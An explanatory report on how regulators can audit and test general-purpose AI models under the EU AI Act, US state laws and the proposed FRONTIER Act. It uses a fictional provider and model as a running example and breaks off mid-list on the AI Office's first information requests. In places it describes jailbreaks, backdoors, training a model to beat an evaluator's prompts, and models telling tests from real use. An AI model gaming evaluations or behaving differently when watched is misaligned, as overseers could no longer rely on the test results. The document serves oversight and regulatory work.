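# Auditing and sandboxing large general-purpose AI models: what regulators can verify

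## What it means to audit or sandbox a general-purpose model

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that can do many tasks and that companies can build into many products. Developers make one by training a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, on large amounts of text, images or other data. The leading models write software, answer questions in science and law, and operate a computer on a user's behalf. Regulators now have to enforce legal duties on the companies that make these models, so they must decide which of the companies' claims they can check, and the main way to check them is an audit.

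### Models, systems and providers

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the products that contain them. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into a variety of other systems. An AI system is a product or service that uses one or more models and has its own interface, tools, safeguards and intended use. The provider is the company that develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it.

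Suppose a company called Calder trains a model called Tern, runs a chat app on it and sells access to it. A bank buys access and builds a customer-service assistant. Calder is the provider of the model and the app, and the bank is the provider of the assistant. Both systems contain the same model, but they differ in the instructions Tern receives, the filters around it and the data it can look up. AI agents, which use a model to carry out tasks over many steps, usually count as systems too. The European Commission reasons that an agent will normally have an interface, which is a component of a system.

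### Evaluation, verification and audit

Although "verification" and "evaluation" overlap in everyday use, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. For example, an outside expert is verifying when she checks Calder's records to confirm that it tested Tern in March, and evaluating when she gives Tern a fresh set of hacking tasks.

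An audit is an independent examination that judges a model against a stated standard, which may be a law, an industry norm or the company's own published policy. Without a standard, a company could do well by promising very little. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a developer whose only claim is "we thought about safety before deploying this system", which an auditor could verify while learning almost nothing.

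Red-teaming is a form of evaluation in which testers search for inputs or situations that make a model or its safeguards fail. It produces examples of failure, and how many testers find depends on their skill and the hours they spend searching. A benchmark instead uses a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule to produce a numerical score. Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability through better prompts, extra tools or further training.

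### Two things called a sandbox

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited programme in which a provider develops or tests a system under a regulator's supervision. Under the AI Act, the provider and the authority agree a written plan covering objectives, conditions, timeframe and methodology, which can include testing in real-world conditions. The Act's definition of a sandbox covers AI systems and does not mention models on their own, so Tern would enter a sandbox as part of a product like the bank's assistant.

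Computer-security engineers also use "sandbox" for an isolated setup that restricts which files, networks and other resources an untrusted program can reach. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, uses "sandboxing" in this sense to mean confining AI agents so that their mistakes stay contained. "Test environment" is a clearer name for this kind of setup. A provider in a regulatory sandbox may well run its tests inside a test environment, but either can exist without the other.

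Confusing regulatory sandboxes with test environments matters because they produce different evidence. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) warn in *AI Sandboxes* that the shared name gives reviewers little help in judging what an experiment has established. A regulatory sandbox produces approvals, plans and reports. They say it helps the regulator learn and documents a process, but cannot by itself validate a system technically or show that it is safe to deploy. A test environment produces logs and measurements, and has no legal standing of its own.

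To interpret those measurements a reviewer has to know how the testers arranged the experiment. Singh and colleagues break the arrangement down into eight parts, written S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R). If Calder tests an email agent built on Tern, the parts might be these:

- U, the system under test: the agent with all its tools
- E, the modelled surroundings: a mock company mail server
- B, the boundary: a network block that stops messages from leaving
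- C, the inputs that testers can vary: the emails they plant in the inbox
- M, the monitors: software that records each action
- I, the means of intervening: a switch that halts the agent
- A, the preserved record: the saved logs and version numbers
- R, the remaining risk: whatever the setup left out, such as the quirks of a real mail server

If the monitoring software failed halfway through, the experiment cannot support a claim about everything the agent did, no matter how tightly the agent was contained. Singh and colleagues generalize this to the rule that a claim about deployment is only as well supported as the weakest piece of evidence it depends on.

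### Why a general-purpose model is harder to audit

A credit-scoring program takes a form with fixed fields and returns a score, and an auditor can compare the scores with who later repaid. A medical device has a stated use, so its maker can test it on the kind of patient it is meant for. The AI Act similarly defines an AI system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose.

Tern has no single intended purpose, and Calder does not know in advance everywhere customers will use it. An error rate that is harmless when the model drafts party invitations could kill someone in a hospital. Brundage and colleagues note that cars and aircraft arrived in well-defined domains, whereas the most capable AI is entering many critical sectors at once. This undermines the traditional safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe, because it depends on a full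 list of hazards before operation begins. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats such a list as infeasible for AI, because developers discover new capabilities and risks only when they test in conditions close to deployment.

The inputs have no practical limit either. A credit form also allows a great many combinations, but every field has a known meaning and range, so an auditor can vary the applicant's income and keep the other fields fixed. Tern accepts any text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 100,000^20, or 10^100, possible messages that are just 20 fragments long. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) concludes that nobody can build a complete understanding of a model from inputs and outputs alone. Testers rely on rules of thumb about which inputs matter, and these have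 proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers that switch its behaviour).

An audited system can also change. Calder may retrain Tern, replace a filter, or rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before each conversation. Brundage and colleagues expect that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to state their conditions and lapse when those conditions no longer hold.

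Even when a model's weights are frozen, its behaviour depends on its scaffolding, the software that builds its prompts, runs its tools and feeds the results back to it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that scaffolding can significantly affect performance without any change to the model. With a web browser and the means to run code, Tern can do things that no test of the bare model would have recorded. An audit of Tern alone therefore leaves questions open about the bank's assistant, and a clean report on the assistant covers only a fraction of what Tern can do elsewhere.

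### What an auditor can reach

Casper and colleagues borrowed three names for levels of access from software testing and added a category for information outside the model.

Black-box access lets an auditor only send inputs and see outputs. An auditor could send Tern 1,000 requests for help with fraud and count how many it answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system. But the auditor cannot see why a request failed. Calder may have trained Tern to refuse, or it may have put a filter in front of a model that would otherwise have answered, and the two can look alike from outside.

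Grey-box access adds some information, such as output probabilities. A language model writes text one fragment at a time and computes a probability for every candidate fragment. Suppose the auditor asks Tern for a fake bank website and gets a refusal. From that single query, she can see that the reply had a 92% chance of opening with "Sorry" and an 8% chance of opening with "Sure". A fraudster who asks twelve times has a chance of 1 − 0.92^12, or about 63%, of getting at least one reply that opens with "Sure".

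White-box access lets an auditor inspect the model's weights and activations (the intermediate values the network computes as it processes an input) and usually retrain the model. The auditor can train a copy of Tern to stop refusing and then ask it again about dangerous chemistry. If it gives accurate answers that her training examples did not contain, the knowledge was already in Tern's weights, even though Tern had refused to share it.

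Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for access to documents, logs and staff. Brundage and colleagues list several such sources: board minutes, approval emails, records of computing use, interviews and casual conversations with employees. From these, an auditor might learn that Calder's safety team tested a copy of Tern saved three weeks before training ended, and that nobody repeated the tests on the version Calder released. She could not have learned this from the released weights. An auditor can have all of a model's weights and still know nothing about its training data or how the company tested it.

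Time limits what outside evaluators can do. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside evaluators had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model. They find that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones.

Researchers use the access labels inconsistently. Charnock and colleagues classify retraining on an evaluator's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues classify retraining as white-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for the logs, system prompts and tool records that a business holds when it deploys someone else's model, and describes an external regulator called in after an incident as a typical black-box investigator. A provider's statement that it gave evaluators "grey-box access" therefore means little without a list of what they received.

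### Four kinds of claim

Suppose that Calder publishes a safety report with Tern, and that it contains these four statements:

- **A fact about records or process:** "We ran our biological-weapons tests on Tern before release."
- **A measured result:** "Tern solves 40% of a set of 200 hacking tasks."
- **The absence of a dangerous property:** "Tern cannot help a novice build a biological weapon."
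- **A forecast of behaviour in use:** "Agents built on Tern will stay within the permissions that customers give them."

Calder's claim that it ran the tests is about a past event, so an auditor can check it by comparing test logs with computing records and asking the engineers who were there. She may not need to query the model at all. Her main difficulty is that Calder may have left something out, such as by running the tests six times and disclosing only one run. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem, meaning the difficulty of confirming that nothing material is missing from what the company has handed over. Even a complete record would not show whether the tests were any good.

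To check the 40%, someone has to repeat the measurement with the same version of Tern, the same prompts and tools, the same number of attempts per task and the same scoring rule. If the 200 tasks are an independent sample from a larger pool, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 200), about 3.5 percentage points, so the result is consistent with a true success rate of roughly 33% to 47%. A score of 36% on a rerun with fresh tasks would not be evidence of dishonesty. A score can also be misleading if the original tasks were in the training data, and an auditor may need access to that data to find out.

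The claim that Tern cannot help build a weapon is different in kind, because a single success would refute it but no number of failures would prove it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but never an upper bound. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes a related distinction between having an ability (competence) and displaying it (performance). In an early example of a large gap between the two, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one common type of memory flaw in a security benchmark. With new scaffolding, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it had several tries.

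Statistics are of limited help here. If testers make 300 attempts and all fail, they can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%, since 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05. But this bound applies only to attempts of the same kind, and an attacker will look for a different kind. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) raises the same doubt about a red team that finds nothing.

Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that evaluators could in principle assess the risk of human misuse of an existing model. The evaluators would have to be better than attackers at finding dangerous uses, perhaps because only they can retrain the model or use a version without safety training, and the weights would have to be safe from theft. Writing in 2024, they thought it extremely likely that evaluations at the time fell short. Calder could support a narrower claim, for instance that a named team, given six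 weeks and the ability to retrain Tern, got no more useful help from it than from published textbooks. A regulator can check that claim because it states a measured result and the conditions of the test.

A forecast about how agents will perform for customers concerns future events. A model that answers 60% of the questions in a test set will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set, as Barnett and Thiergart observe, but real tasks are not drawn from that set. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that test results before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk afterwards. The report adds that models have more often been able to tell tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.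 Support for Calder's forecast has to include an argument that the test conditions resemble the customers' conditions, and then monitoring data, complaints and incident reports from actual use. Those records begin only after release, and each update to Tern or to a customer's tools makes the older records less useful for predicting how the agents will behave.

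## What the law requires and what regulators may demand

Before a regulator can check any of Calder's four statements, the law has to require Calder to produce evidence or give outsiders access. The EU can compel a provider to hand over documents and open its model to testing. The UK and the US federal government mostly test models by agreement, while several American states have passed or proposed their own requirements.

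### What providers in the EU must do

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's one-page list, gives these main duties:

- keep technical documentation of the model
- give companies that build on the model the information they need
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a detailed summary of the content used in training

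The two documentation duties do not apply to free open-source models unless the models carry systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must evaluate the model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*), and must conduct and document adversarial testing, or red-teaming. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those from the model's development as well as its use (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). Finally, it must report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model against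 theft and attack.

Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough. The regulator has a simple case if Calder has no record of red-teaming Tern, but if Calder shows that three employees spent two days typing hostile prompts, the regulator has to argue that this fell short of the state of the art, which specialists disagree about. Anka Reuel, a Stanford AI evaluation researcher, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively.

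Providers can show they meet these duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Those that do not sign it must show compliance another way. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission can fine providers from 2 August 2026.

### From an information request to a fine

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, normally starts by requesting documents. Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, plus anything else it needs to assess compliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Calder remains responsible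 for any answers its lawyers send on its behalf.

The AI Office may also evaluate the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it may do so to assess compliance if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. An investigation of systemic risk does not depend on a failed information request, so the Office could go directly to testing if the panel warned it that Tern had become unusually good at hacking. In both cases, the Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

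Before it requests information or demands access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, which can cover internal testing, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk. This lets the Office find out what information exists before it drafts a formal demand. Otherwise, a poorly targeted request could return thousands of pages but miss the relevant test log.

According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request risk mitigation only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. In response to a recall request, Calder can switch off a model that it runs on its own computers, but if it had published Tern's weights, other people would keep their copies.

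Under Article 101, fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). If Calder had a turnover of €20 billion, it could be fined up to €600 million. A company can also be fined for refusing access to a model, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

### The access that the Commission can order

The Act gives little detail on what access means. Article 92 mentions application programming interfaces (APIs), through which one program sends requests to another, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". In July 2026, the European Commission added the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*.

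Article 2 of the regulation covers far more than black-box access. The Commission may ask for:

- the model's weights
- its source code
- the infrastructure that hosts it
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state during an interaction
- every level of access that the provider's employees have

Under the last item, Calder cannot tell the Commission that no unfiltered version of Tern exists for testing if its own safety researchers can run one. But the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission could not demand Tern's weights merely to check a copyright policy. A provider could also argue in court that the regulation goes beyond the Act, because Article 92 names source code but not weights.

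The Commission's decision must specify the technical means, the conditions and a time limit, and it may set minimum speeds. Speed can determine whether a test is possible. Suppose evaluators want to run Tern 300 times on each of 200 hacking tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. This would take 250 days at 10 runs an hour, but two and a half days at 1,000 an hour. The regulation forbids technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation, and a low limit on requests could be such a constraint.

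The Commission may also require the provider to disable any logging that could record the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. Logs would show Calder which dangers the evaluators suspected and which prompts they used. Calder could then train Tern to refuse those prompts, and Tern would do better on a later test even if it were no safer. If logging is off, the evaluators need to keep a full record of their own in case Calder disputes the results. They also need to confirm that the logging has really stopped, which they can hardly do through an API alone.

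Article 5 allows the Commission to use all these powers before it opens formal proceedings. In urgent cases it can also order interim measures at that stage, including keeping a model off the market. To do so, it must identify a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and make a prima facie finding (one based on first appearances) that the provider has broken the Act. Even if Tern proved able to disable hospital networks, the Commission could not order interim measures unless Calder appeared to have broken the Act.

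These powers also depend on whether a case concerns a model or a system. The AI Office supervises both Tern and Calder's own chat app because the same company makes both, while national authorities supervise most systems that other companies build. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains this division. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, gave the AI Office the power to conduct on-site inspections, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports. That power applies to the AI systems the Office supervises, and Articles 91 and 92 contain no equivalent right to enter Calder's offices in a case about the model alone.

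### Who may carry out the tests

The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Under Article 4 of the implementing regulation, it can choose them through an open call, from a standing list or through public procurement, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. The panel has 60 members who serve two-year terms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*.

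Under Article 3, the Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It must also consider any contracts the expert has had with the provider concerned, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. A researcher who tested Tern for Calder nine months ago could still test it for the Commission, if the Commission judged her independent. She would have to declare her interests, and Calder could submit reasoned objections to her appointment.

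A strict ban would probably leave the Commission with few people to choose from. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that many evaluation organisations are small and depend financially on the companies whose models they test. They also worry about evaluators who hold shares in a developer or later accept a job there. They compare the danger to that of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. Past contracts give evaluators knowledge as well as a conflict of interest, so the Commission will have to judge each case.

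The Code of Practice separately covers outside evaluators whom providers engage themselves. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to using adequately qualified independent evaluators for models with systemic risk, in addition to their internal tests. A provider is exempt if it can show that the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It may also proceed without outside evaluators if it searched early and found nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

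The exception for a failed search could become important, because qualified evaluators are scarce. Calder might publish a call with difficult terms, receive no suitable applications and proceed with its own tests. The AI Office would then have to examine whether the search was genuine. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, identifies another gap in the Code, which provides for evaluators to have "appropriate access" without defining the term.

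The legal basis for requiring outside evaluators is also less certain than officials suggest. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists in November 2026 that the Act obliges providers of very capable models to use external experts. The testing duty in Article 55 requires model evaluation and adversarial testing but does not mention outsiders. The AI Office connects outside evaluation to the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks and relies on the Code for the specifics. A provider that has not signed the Code could argue that strong internal testing is enough.

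The AI Office is working out what "qualified" and "independent" should mean. In July 2026 it presented a proposed scoring system to experts from 19 organisations, and in October it published a report on the discussion. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* page says that evaluators should have expertise in the relevant field, skill in assessing systemic risk, and freedom from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants suggested clarifying the scoring and the criteria for financial and management independence. The Office describes its position as provisional, so providers cannot yet treat a particular score as approval.

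The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the July workshop states that the scoring system does not extend to experts whom the Commission appoints. The same researcher could therefore face one independence test when Calder hires her and another when the Commission appoints her. Another workshop, planned for January 2027, concerns the Commission's interest in evaluators who work inside companies.

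### State laws and the proposed FRONTIER Act

American states have mostly started by requiring disclosure. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework, report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A developer must disclose how far it used outside assessors, but it does not have to hire an auditor. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports. These laws make it easier to catch a company breaking its published promises, but they leave much of the checking to the company.

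Illinois SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. Two California bills introduced in 2025 address the auditors. SB 813 proposed a role for private bodies in certifying AI models, and AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors with a way to report misconduct. Requiring audits is of little use if a company can choose an unqualified auditor, so states that require them will eventually need rules like these.

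A bill in the US House of Representatives, Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would combine both approaches. It covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and divides companies by size. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

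Every large developer would hire an independent auditor once a year to check whether it had complied with its own safety framework. The auditor would get timely access to the records, staff and systems reasonably needed for the work. The company could pay for the audit but could not link the payment to the result, and neither side could have a financial interest in the other. The company could still make the auditor work on its premises or restrict note-taking, and an auditor who had to reconstruct a disputed test from memory would be at a disadvantage even if she had seen every file.

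The bill tries in two ways to stop a company from passing its audit by promising very little. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and every very large developer would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation". This organisation would assess whether the framework and safeguards were adequate and report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. It would have to describe any material limits on its access. The government could order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings, and could see the unredacted report and its supporting materials.

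Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This standard is ambitious because even a verifier with complete access could only forecast the probability of a disaster. Verifiers still have a reason to report problems, since their organisation could lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected. The exception is if the organisation had found the weakness and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

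A very large developer that denied its verifier access could pay up to $1 million for each day of the violation. A 30-day violation would cost at most $30 million, whereas the EU's maximum fine for a company with $5 billion in turnover would be $150 million. But the bill would give the government more power in an emergency than the EU's rules do. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, even without finding that the company had broken the law.

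None of this is law, and any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. Its supporters would then have to reintroduce it in a Congress controlled by the Democrats, who won both chambers in the November elections (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### Testing by agreement

Federal testing in the United States is voluntary. A June 2026 executive order provides for the government to preview "covered models" before anyone else outside the company. A classified threshold determines which models the order covers, which RUSI contrasts with the EU's published legal basis. The administration also decided not to publish its framework for voluntary model reviews, people familiar with a meeting on the subject told Semafor. Companies that officials have not briefed may hesitate to volunteer for a review without knowing its terms, and outsiders would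 struggle to interpret a company's statement that its model had passed.

In September 2026 President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. The companies pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted by NPR. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. If Calder signed it and then dismissed its auditor, the government could criticise it but not fine it under the accord.

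The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has no statutory power to demand a model, so it too depends on companies' consent. Its technical staff and established relationships with developers have sometimes given it better access than a regulator that is due to gain legal powers. In spring 2026, it was the only public authority in Europe to have tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

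A company may be more willing to give access to a tester that cannot fine it. RUSI reports that AI companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. Voluntary testing can therefore produce evidence that a regulator would struggle to obtain, but the company can refuse a test, limit it or end the arrangement. The results also don't cover companies that chose not to take part.

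### Legal power and practical reach

The Commission was in a weak position in May 2026. OpenAI had offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for security work, but it had met with Anthropic four or five times without getting access to Mythos. The Decoder reports that a Commission spokesman would not say whether it had asked for Mythos access. He also could not say which EU bodies would use OpenAI's model or what precautions would keep such access from becoming a security risk.

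The episode shows that the AI Office needs more than a legal right to test a powerful hacking model. It also needs specialists, secure computers and a decision about who may access them. An order to hand over weights would be hard to use without secure storage. The episode does not show that Article 92 fails, because the Commission's enforcement powers began only that August.

Another government can also block access to a model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company suspended access for all customers in response. RUSI concludes that allied users can lose a leading model overnight if the US government chooses.

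The same would presumably apply to European officials, who would have been foreign nationals under the order. If the AI Office had been evaluating Fable 5 that day, Anthropic would have had to choose between disobeying the Commerce Department and cutting off the Commission, which can fine a provider for refusing access. The AI Act cannot resolve that conflict because EU law does not release an American company from American export controls. The Commission could still demand documents, though export rules might restrict some technical information too.

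The Act is also limited to models that a provider places on the EU market, and it excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before that point, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. If Calder trained a successor called Tern 2 and used it only in its Californian offices, the AI Office probably could not order an evaluation, even if Tern 2 were more dangerous than any model on sale.

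The AI Act can apply to a model even when it is used internally. In its questions and answers, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission says that a provider places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own system and makes that system available or puts it into service. A model used for purely internal processes is exempt if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. If Calder's Dublin office ran its operations on Tern 2, Calder would have a harder time arguing that the AI Act did not apply. The FRONTIER Act would avoid much of this argument because it expressly covers risks from internal use.

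### Whether the EU has begun an evaluation

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the AI Office had opened an Article 92 evaluation. Its known steps against providers were information requests, sent in August and November. ECO reports that Virkkunen said in November that such requests always come first and that investigations were also possible. Later that month, campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Uuk adds that they wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about computing use and test results, because the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves.

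The Commission is preparing for this work. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 23 November the scientific panel discussed the scope of its initial work on evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control. The Commission's page *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* mentions the AI Office's "first enforcement actions" and the panel's questions for OpenAI and Anthropic, but no evaluation of either company's models. Article 92 does not require the Office to announce an evaluation when it starts, so one could already be under way.

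## Evidence from documents and company statements

The AI Office has announced no model evaluation of its own, so its evidence about the largest models is mainly what their providers have written. A regulator can learn from a document that a policy exists or that somebody recorded a test, but someone still has to check most of the provider's other claims.

### What providers write down

Technical documentation describes the model and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, includes details of how the provider developed it. Calder gives it to the AI Office on request, so the Office may not read it until something has gone wrong.

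A safety and security framework is a company's standing policy on dangerous models. It sets out which risks the company tests for and which results would trigger stronger safeguards. A model report describes how the company applied that policy to one model, including the tests, the results and the reasons for releasing it. Companies that follow the Code of Practice give both documents to the AI Office. Many also publish a "system card" when they release a model. It contains much of the same information, but the company has more freedom to decide what to include.

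The summary of training content is public. *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), explains that providers must list the main data collections and describe their other sources. This also applies to open-source models. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025, and the European Commission makes some allowance if they cannot find all the information despite their best efforts.

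| Document | What a reader can settle | What remains the company's word |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Calder has described how it built Tern | The description is accurate and complete |
| Safety and security framework | A policy exists and sets certain thresholds | Staff follow it |
| Model report or system card | Calder reported a test and a result | The score is right, and Calder left out no worse one |
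| Training-content summary | Calder published it and named certain sources | The list is complete |

Suppose Calder promises in its framework to add extra safeguards if Tern solves more than half of the 200 hacking tasks, and then reports a score of 40% in the model report. A reader can confirm that Calder followed its own rule when it released Tern without those safeguards, but cannot tell from these two documents whether the score is correct or whether half was a sensible threshold.

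Comparing documents can expose errors that no single document reveals. If Calder tells its customers that Tern's training data run to the end of June, and tells the AI Office that it finished its safety tests in May, it must have tested an earlier version of Tern. Providers send their notifications and other filings through the EU SEND platform, which the European Commission says protects their confidentiality, integrity and authenticity. Calder would therefore struggle to deny later that it had sent a particular version of a filing, but the filing could still contain false statements.

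### Checking a compute claim

A regulator can check a statement about a physical quantity against records that the safety team did not write. One example is the amount of computing used in training, which matters legally because the EU AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations.

Suppose Calder declares that it trained Tern with 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Its technical documentation gives 200 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. Tokens are the fragments into which developers split text, and active parameters are the weights that the model uses for each token, which in some designs are only a fraction of the total. Processing one token takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more. So:

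training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25

Calder's own figures put Tern at twice the declared amount. The company might reply that "15 trillion" was a mistake and that it trained on 7.5 trillion tokens, which would reduce the total to 9 × 10^24. The regulator would then need records of the hardware.

If Calder used 10,000 chips and each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the cluster performed 4 × 10^18 operations a second. At that rate, the larger run takes 4.5 million seconds, or about 52 days, and the smaller one takes about 26 days. Purchase or rental contracts show how many chips Calder had. Logs from the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, show how long the job ran. Electricity records are a third check. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the cluster needs 14 megawatts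 and uses about 17.5 gigawatt-hours in 52 days, or half that in 26 days.

The sustained speed is the weak point. A chip with a peak of 10^15 operations a second that sustains 4 × 10^14 is running at 40% of its peak. If the logs show a 52-day run, Calder could say that faults and a slow network had cut this to 20%. If that were true, the total really would be 9 × 10^24 operations. Electricity records would not settle the matter, because chips still draw power while waiting for data. Training logs could, because the cluster would have processed about 3.3 million tokens a second at 40% and 1.7 million at 20%.

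Even a perfect match covers only the run that Calder declared. If the company did some of the training on rented chips in another country, neither its scheduler nor its electricity bill would include it. Later training can also push a model over the threshold. If Calder honestly reports 9 × 10^24 operations and then uses another 2 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the scores, the total is 1.1 × 10^25. The simple formula tends to underestimate the compute used in that stage, because the model also has to generate the attempts and developers may discard many of them.

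The AI Office can draw on six external studies released by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, which include ways to assess the computing, capabilities and risks of general-purpose models (European Commission, 2025). A correct compute figure would help a regulator put Tern in a legal category, but the regulator would still know little about how dangerous the model was.

### The first information requests

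The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* page calls technical compliance dialogues the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Dialogue proved insufficient within a month of the powers taking effect.

Accounts differ on the date of the requests. Mondaq gives 29 August 2026, which cannot be right because Borak (2026), a reporter for the regulatory news service MLex, covered them on 26 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, and Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, both date them to 24 August. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen, which Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* places on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

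The requests went to two groups. Developers of some of the most advanced models received questions about safety and security. Mondaq reports that these covered:

- protection of the models against physical, human and AI-related risks
- evaluation by independent outsiders
- monitoring of the models once they are on the market

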